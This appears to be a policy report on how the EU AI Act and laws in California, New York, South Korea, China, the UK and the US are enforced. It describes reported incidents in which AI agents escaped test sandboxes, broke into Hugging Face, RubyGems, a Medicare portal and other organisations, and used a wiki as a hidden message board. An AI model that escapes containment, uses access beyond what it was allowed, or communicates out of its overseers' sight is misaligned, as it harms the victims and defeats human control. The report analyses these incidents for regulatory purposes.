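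These arrangements protect the provider better than the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many proposals for secure testing for this reason. One proposal would require the developer to view and approve all of the evaluator's code.

A secure enclave is meant to protect both the provider's weights and the evaluator's questions. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with a key that the computer's owner cannot read, and it produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The provider sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions only after each has checked that fingerprint. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

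In a 2024 trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an enclave run by the non-profit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial as a success that kept the biology questions and the model's weights private. But according to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the test set had only five rows.

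Trask and colleagues published a pilot in November 2026 that involved real secrets. Google supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from the private reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and judged the answers itself. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. Enclaves of this kind slow computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than this slowdown.

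The pilot used a single chip, so it does not yet give the AI Office a method for the largest models, which need many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away and warned that existing chips might not withstand a determined attacker. AVERI was also unable to inspect some of Google's code.

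A regulator should worry most that Google both ran the cloud and developed the model. Its services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the user. Google's dual role may be acceptable between willing partners, but in an investigation of Google, the Commission would want someone else to run the cloud or at least check the fingerprint.

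Enclaves also suit fixed lists of questions better than open-ended investigations. In the pilot's system, both sides must approve the code before it runs, although each can hide parts of it that provably send nothing out. An expert who wants to follow up a strange answer with a different kind of test would probably have to submit new code and wait for the provider to approve it.

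## How have the powers been used since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Commission questioned providers, publicly reminded them that it could recall a model, and then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further. In early December 2026, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to those two companies and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

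### A year of talks

Before August 2026, the European Commission could only make requests of providers, which it did through technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the approach as "very cooperative". The Commission said that once it could impose fines, the AI Office would continue the dialogues and, if anything, intensify them.

Two incidents tested this approach shortly before the new powers took effect. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had used two of its models (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model.

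OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, during an internal cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

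Two more OpenAI incidents came to light in September:

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents target RubyGems, an online software registry, in May** | Independent researchers, 11 September | None by 18 September |
| **OpenAI models break into Hugging Face in July** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| **Anthropic's model enters three organisations** | Anthropic | Unclear, but Anthropic informed the Commission |
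| **OpenAI agents use a German-language wiki as a message board** | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |

### Did the EU learn of the break-in from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

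On 31 July, however, a Commission official told reporters in Brussels that both providers had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The source for this statement, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, is weak because it is a reposted article, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Benifei was therefore probably wrong about what the Commission knew, although the public and other companies did have to wait for the blog post.

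The complaint fits the RubyGems incident better. The researchers who exposed it said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. Four months after the incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report.

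The sources disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed one, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not. The Commission declined to say when it received the report Cornelißen mentions, so it is impossible to tell which source is right, or whether OpenAI filed the report only after the story broke.

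A provider that fails to report an incident has not necessarily broken the law. Providers must report only "serious" incidents, which the Act defines mostly by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident in which agents write on a wiki probably does not meet that definition. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. That reading may be correct, but it leaves the AI Office unaware of small failures that could be early signs of a larger one.

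### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. On 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date. Some accounts give 1 September. That was when the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

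According to Euractiv, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but put its safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Many reports are less precise, saying only that more than 30 providers received these requests.

The AI Office sent its formal copyright requests only to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This is how an enforcement ladder is supposed to work, with formal demands coming only after a milder approach has failed or a company has visibly missed a duty.

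In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in very close dialogue with some of them.

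Euractiv also reported that a company that ignores a request will receive another one before it risks a fine for not responding. Article 91 does not require this second request. If the report is right, the AI Office has added a step to the enforcement process, which may explain why it called its letters "simple" requests.

### A public mention of recall

On 11 September, the day the researchers published their findings on RubyGems, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

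Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing the law in answer to a question, and the Commission did not announce any step towards a recall. It said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say whether they had received formal requests.

Cooperation continued in the meantime. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission said it was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers.

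### From October to December

On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The experts also discussed whether people can still monitor such models, as well as self-improving AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told them the AI Office had asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

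Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient.

Stanciuc dates these requests to October, but the AI Office may have sent them earlier. In a speech in Dublin on the day of the Euronews report, Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring as topics, much the same as in August. In September, the Commission refused to say whether the two companies were among the recipients.

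The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to a news report summarised by Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. It could open them in December, or the decision could slip to January. Stanciuc's article of 6 December, which repeats the report, gives no sign that the Commission had decided by then. Opening proceedings would mean only that the Commission was considering a fine, not that either company had broken the law.

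### Does the Act apply inside a laboratory?

Before fining either company, the Commission would have to show that the AI Act applies to the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing models at the time.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. According to Constantin, lawyers quoted in October took a similar view. Article 3(63) of the Act supports them. It does not count a model used for research, development or prototyping before release as a general-purpose AI model, so most of a provider's duties seem to start only with release. According to the European Commission, the duty to notify it starts earlier, when a provider knows that it is developing one of the most advanced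 models.

There are four main arguments on the other side, and they differ a good deal in strength.

DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* makes the best argument against applying the exemption in Article 2(8). It points out that OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe and therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only testing "prior to" release, not later tests of the same model. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did the damage, or that the tested version differed from the one on sale, for example because it lacked some safeguards. The Commission has good reason to ask for the technical records, because only they can settle this.

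The second argument relies on Article 55, under which providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Under Recital 115, providers should also report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little meaning. It would still have some, however, because companies keep developing models that are already on the market. A recital also cannot override an article.

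People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a third argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's poor risk management rather than the test itself. This argument would be strong if the company used the same inadequate methods for a model it was selling, but much weaker if the failure affected only an unreleased model.

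Finally, a court would probably reject the argument that an agent loose in another company's servers was being tested in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a trial, and OpenAI did not intend to hold one there.

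*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems right. If only an unreleased model had escaped, the exemption would be much harder to get around, although such a model may well be more dangerous than any on sale. Anthropic's duty to report depends largely on whether the model involved was on the EU market at the time.

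OpenAI's incident report does not settle the question. The Commission's reporting template states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company can also report an incident as a precaution and later argue that it did not have to.

If the Act does not apply, victims may still be able to sue, but the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of deciding which company is responsible for the harm.

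### The problem of dates

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Even if the Act applies to them, the Commission probably cannot fine a provider for a breach that ended before that date, as explained earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the Code of Practice, and the Commission had promised signatories some leniency during the first year.

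The Commission would therefore need a breach that continued into August or began later. An inadequate risk assessment could qualify if the company kept selling the model without correcting the assessment. Failure to report a serious incident could also qualify, because a company that is late must still report. A misleading answer to one of the recent requests would be the simplest case, because the Commission could fine the company without proving anything about its conduct in July. The November question about how the companies had changed their practices may have been partly meant to find out whether any failure had continued.

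The Commission can act without winning this dispute. If it has reason to think that a released model poses a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model as it is today, whatever the legal status of the July test. It can then require better safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern.

### Has dialogue worked?

There is some evidence that the Commission learned more by not treating every conversation as the start of a prosecution. Both companies told it about their incidents early, before it could punish them for staying silent. They also volunteered documents, and OpenAI changed how it reports incidents.

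But OpenAI changed its reporting during a public scandal, after outside researchers had exposed one incident and while current and former employees of AI companies were voicing concerns. Nobody outside the company can say how much the AI Office contributed to the change. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were also insufficient, as one would expect when companies decide for themselves how much to reveal. DIGITAL SME observes that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from the company responsible, although Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently.

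In November, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent the open letter mentioned earlier to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in incidents where developers lost control. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of enforcement measures, "from evaluations to market removal and fines".

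Taken literally, this goes too far, because a regulator should not use every sanction just to prove that it can. But the signatories have a good case for evaluations. Two rounds of questions produce only the companies' own descriptions, while testing the models would give the AI Office independent evidence.

### Was the response proportionate?

On the public record, the Commission has not been heavy-handed. It asked for information informally before demanding it, and it put different questions to different companies. The November questions were closely tied to the incidents and were certainly a suitable way to find out what happened. It is hard to think of a milder way that the Commission had not already tried.

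A recall, however, would fail the suitability test for these incidents, since taking a released model off the market does not stop a company from testing an unreleased one internally. Better containment of tests would address the problem directly, with far less disruption to customers. A recall could be justified only if the released version also turned out to be dangerous. Regnier's remark may have reminded providers of the Commission's powers, but they had little reason to expect a recall over these incidents.

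The AI Office's treatment of different companies raises a fairness problem. In August, a small developer that had ignored an email about copyright could receive a formal demand, while a leading company whose model had broken into other organisations might not, because it was already talking to the Office. Yeung objects to the enforcement pyramid on similar grounds, arguing that it rewards cooperation instead of responding to the seriousness of the breach. The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic largely corrected this imbalance, if it existed.

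Opening proceedings this winter would be easy to defend if the replies left serious doubts, because it is a limited step that would give the companies clearer procedural rights. The pace would not be especially slow compared with enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that act against a large platform, X, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, according to Christoph. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

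However, speed matters more for safety than for fines. By December, nearly five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies had since released or tested newer models. If a weakness in how the companies contain their tests caused the break-in, the AI Office needed to know by August whether they had fixed it.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office may have relied on questions partly because they take few resources to send. A few officials can write to 30 companies, whereas a single evaluation of an advanced model needs specialists, computing power and secure facilities. But officials also have to check the answers, which would come to 6,000 pages if all 30 companies sent 200 pages each.

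Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter. The report found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising model providers by 2030. The 160 figure is an advocacy group's target, and reliable figures for the team's current staff and budget are hard to find. Christoph adds that the Commission had more staff for the Digital Services Act, as well as years of experience from competition cases. The Digital Omnibus has since given the AI Office many AI systems to supervise as well as the models.

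In June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of outside experts, including specialists in advanced AI and technical auditing. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But most of the panel's members work in academia, so they can't replace permanent staff who follow the same companies week after week.

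### What outsiders cannot know

The Commission has not published the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic or their replies, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect most of what the companies send. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the questions were narrow enough, the deadlines reasonable, or the answers complete. They also cannot tell whether the companies concealed something important from the documents that the AI Office found insufficient, or whether the officials simply wanted more detail.

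The same is true of the year of talks. If an official persuaded a provider to delay a risky release or repeat a weak test, neither side had much reason to announce it. The public hears mostly about the problems that the talks failed to solve, which makes the talks look less effective than they may have been. But a regulator that had achieved very little in private could also claim confidential successes, and nobody outside could disprove the claim.

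## How do other governments enforce duties on AI developers and protect their information?

Fines for breaking AI laws are much smaller outside the European Union, and most of the laws are so new that no regulator is known to have imposed a fine under them. California, New York and South Korea have passed statutes that resemble parts of the AI Act. China has enforced its rules for longer, but they deal mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements, and the US Congress has not agreed on a law.

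| | Enforcer | Step before a penalty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | Attorney general, through the courts | None required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
| **New York (RAISE Act)** | Attorney general, through the courts; a state office for missing filings | None required; notice and hearing for missing filings | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for missing filings | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
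| **South Korea (AI Basic Act)** | Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective order, for most duties | 30 million won (about $21,000) | In force since January 2026; most fines deferred |
| **China (Interim Measures)** | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Warning or order to correct | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 and in use |
| **United Kingdom** | No AI regulator | – | None specific to AI | Voluntary testing |

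### California

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send that office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

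In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, by suing. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, or not complying with its own framework, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in every 13 minutes. Lawmakers had planned a maximum of $10 million but cut it late in the process, according to another analysis by the Legislature.

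The attorney general can sue without first sending a warning or requesting information. The developer's main protection is that it pays nothing until a judge has heard both sides. In the EU, the Commission imposes the fine first, and judges review it only if the provider goes to court.

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. But the frameworks must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 therefore clearly covers unreleased models used inside the company, whereas the AI Act may not.

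The penalties in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cover only large developers. A start-up with revenue of $5 million that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty, whereas under the AI Act it could in theory be fined €15 million. Neither result is proportionate. The Legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may be necessary.

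California protects developers' information partly by collecting less of it. The state receives only a summary of a company's internal risk assessment. This keeps most technical secrets out of government files, but the company decides what goes into the summary. An earlier version of the state's bill would have made these assessments public.

In the documents they publish, developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted records for five years, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt.

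According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the public cannot use the state's Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, reports on internal risks or reports from whistleblowers. The state may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials must consider the risk to trade secrets, but the developer cannot veto the transfer. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised annual figures on incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

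### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California has moved faster than the Commission in responding to the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He sued in mid-November, while the Commission was still asking questions. SB 53 did not require him to escalate in stages.

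In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, such as health and safety.

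Nuisance law handles near misses better than SB 53's reporting rules do. Late in drafting SB 53, lawmakers limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may not qualify, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A nuisance claim doesn't have to fit a listed category of incident, and a court can order a company to remove the danger as well as pay damages. However, nobody can say in advance how a judge will apply nuisance law to a failed containment test, whereas a developer can read SB 53 and know roughly what it must do.

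The case will also test confidentiality. Lawsuits are normally public, so OpenAI would have to ask the court to seal sensitive documents.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

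The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. As in California, only large developers risk the main penalties, and the attorney general has to sue to obtain them.

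New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the developer's contacts and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This resembles a licence, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the office must give the company notice and a hearing before it can impose this. Large developers also pay the office's running costs, which should help it avoid the staff shortage at the AI Office.

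The office may adopt rules that require more information, for example on what a developer did after an incident. This power is the nearest equivalent in the two states' AI laws to the Commission's requests for information, although the office would set general rules rather than question one company. The office cannot demand access to a model or order its withdrawal.

Developers can redact published documents on much the same grounds as in California. The office must restrict reports on internal use to authorised staff and take reasonable precautions against leaks. The amended act sets no date for deleting the reports and does not guarantee that a developer can object before the office passes them to another authority.

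One exemption from New York's public records law appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal risks submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably correct this, because a separate sentence exempts any report that the office sends to another authority, and protecting only the copy would be absurd.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers many kinds of AI, but its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

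According to the legal publisher Chambers, Article 43(1) allows a fine of up to 30 million won for not telling users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, or disobeying a corrective order. The first two grounds don't require an earlier order, so Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* oversimplifies when it reports that the ministry can fine only companies that ignore its orders. That description does fit the safety duties. If a developer skips a risk assessment, the ministry has to order it to do the assessment before it can impose a fine.

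The Korean law firm Shin & Kim finds the same distinction in the transparency rules. A company that fails to label AI-generated content faces a corrective order, but one that fails to give users advance notice faces a fine.

A compulsory order before the fine gives companies fair warning, but a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in enough to cover the maximum fine in 17 seconds. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension would hurt the company far more than the fine, provided it obeys. The fine for disobeying is still only 30 million won, so compliance depends mostly on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

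A foreign company normally needs a Korean representative only if it is large, for instance with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million). But a smaller company may also need one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

The ministry is deferring fines and investigations for at least the first year, except in exceptional cases. The privacy association IAPP has published a critique arguing that this removes the threat of punishment that makes rules effective, and that the low maximum fine would hardly restore it. The criticism is convincing, especially about investigations. The Commission also went a year without fines, but its AI Office used that time to question companies. The ministry will know less about the companies when its grace period ends because it is deferring investigations.

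The act punishes leaks more harshly than breaches of its safety rules. Members of the national AI committee who disclose secrets they learned through their work face up to three years in prison, while companies that break the safety rules face no criminal penalties.

### China

In China, the most important enforcement step comes before release. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, filing works much like licensing, because officials test the service and companies wait for official acceptance before launching it.

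A filing reveals much about how a company controls its model. It includes the security assessment, the rules workers followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The accompanying technical standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions. Much of this concerns political and other forbidden content rather than the catastrophic risks that California's law covers.

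During an inspection, a company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. The officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The Interim Measures contain no procedure like the Commission's for marking secrets or objecting before disclosure. The authorities publish a list of the services that have completed the process.

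If a company breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 provides for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem by a deadline. The authorities can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. Penalties under other laws can be much heavier, such as fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover under China's personal information law.

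Chinese authorities have used their enforcement powers against AI services. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website, ordered it to improve its checks and made it switch off text generation for 15 days. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Most were small apps rather than leading models, so the figure is weak evidence of how the authorities would treat a large developer whose model was dangerous.

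The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover a model that escaped during an internal test, and the AI Act may not cover it either.

### The United Kingdom

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but only if their developers agree. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. If a developer refuses access, the institute cannot fine it or delay the release.

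Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway, because the institute has unusual expertise and a developer can learn about a weakness before criminals do. But a company can choose when and on what terms to give access. According to TIME magazine, Google gave the institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 only after releasing it.

British regulators can use general laws against AI developers. For example, the data protection authority could fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for training a model on private messages without a legal basis. It has no comparable power over a model that helps people make weapons.

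The agreements are the main protection for what developers share. The institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. It can refuse to release information that a company provided in confidence, and it can withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger. A developer that distrusts these safeguards can share less, which a provider in the EU cannot do once it receives a formal request.

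### What Washington has proposed

The United States has no federal statute comparable to SB 53, and several proposals compete to become the first:

| Proposal in 2026 | Penalty | Who would see what |
|---|---|---|
| **House discussion draft (June)** | Up to $1 million a day | Licensed private auditors examine developers and report to a federal centre |
| **Secure A.I. Development Act** | At least $100,000 a day | The National Security Agency (NSA) receives model weights 21 days before release |
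| **Schatz–Warner bill (24 September)** | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | A new AI Safety Board evaluates risks |

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the last of these, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the board would be part of the Department of Commerce and set enforceable standards. By early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

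A single violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $91 million under the Schatz–Warner bill. That is far below the AI Act's maximum for the largest providers, but 91 times California's maximum for one violation.

The House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the auditor would check their compliance twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the July text of their FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the auditors assess "very large" developers.

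Private auditors could keep most technical details out of government files and spare the state from recruiting scarce experts. But an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, and the threat of losing its licence may not be enough to prevent this. Developers also worry about their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection that the audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs’ trade secrets and private records".

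Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would intrude further. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA, a US intelligence agency, their weights and details of how the model runs. If the Act covers foreign companies, France's Mistral would have to hand over its weights, its most valuable asset, before selling a new model in the United States. Most safety tests do not require a copy of the weights, so this demand would very probably fail the EU's proportionality test.

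The bill's penalty is also unusual because $100,000 a day is the minimum. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would owe a year's revenue after 50 days. However, the law firm King & Spalding notes that the attorney general would have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply before enforcing the law.

### Attempts to override the states

Several federal proposals would also weaken state laws. The House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's duties closely follow those of California, New York and a similar Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws too. In exchange,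 the Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains.

President Donald Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Following an executive order, the attorney general created a unit in January to challenge such laws in court, according to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department then moved to join a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado in April. According to the law firm Proskauer, this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

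The Colorado case has little bearing on California's and New York's laws. The US Department of Justice argues in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* that Colorado's rules against discrimination by AI violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument does not apply to a duty to report safety incidents. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states keep their powers unless Congress or a court removes them.

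For now, American AI developers answer mainly to the states, and Congress may not act soon. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, when Trump still opposed regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw more support for strict rules among the new members but pointed out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

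### Who should have told Australia?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

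Staying silent for nearly three months may not have broken any AI law. Australia had no statute on advanced models. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, so any duty to report would have fallen on the portal's operator, who may not have noticed the intrusion. California's law requires reports to California, and only for incidents that meet its narrow definition. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline did not yet apply.

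Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to a regulator elsewhere, the Australian government might not have heard about it. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of who may receive California's reports includes no foreign governments. New York's office will be allowed, but not required, to send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees secrecy, and Australia had no AI regulator to make one.

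Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring a developer to alert the owner of any computer system its model enters without permission. The owner needs to know when the intrusion happened, what the model did and which weakness it used, and the developer can share all of this without revealing how it trained the model. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains such a duty, and the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the victims.

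## How do regulators of other products escalate?

AI laws are all too new to show how an enforcement ladder performs over many years. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and consumer goods have used such ladders for decades, and the European Commission has been fining online platforms under the Digital Services Act since December 2025.

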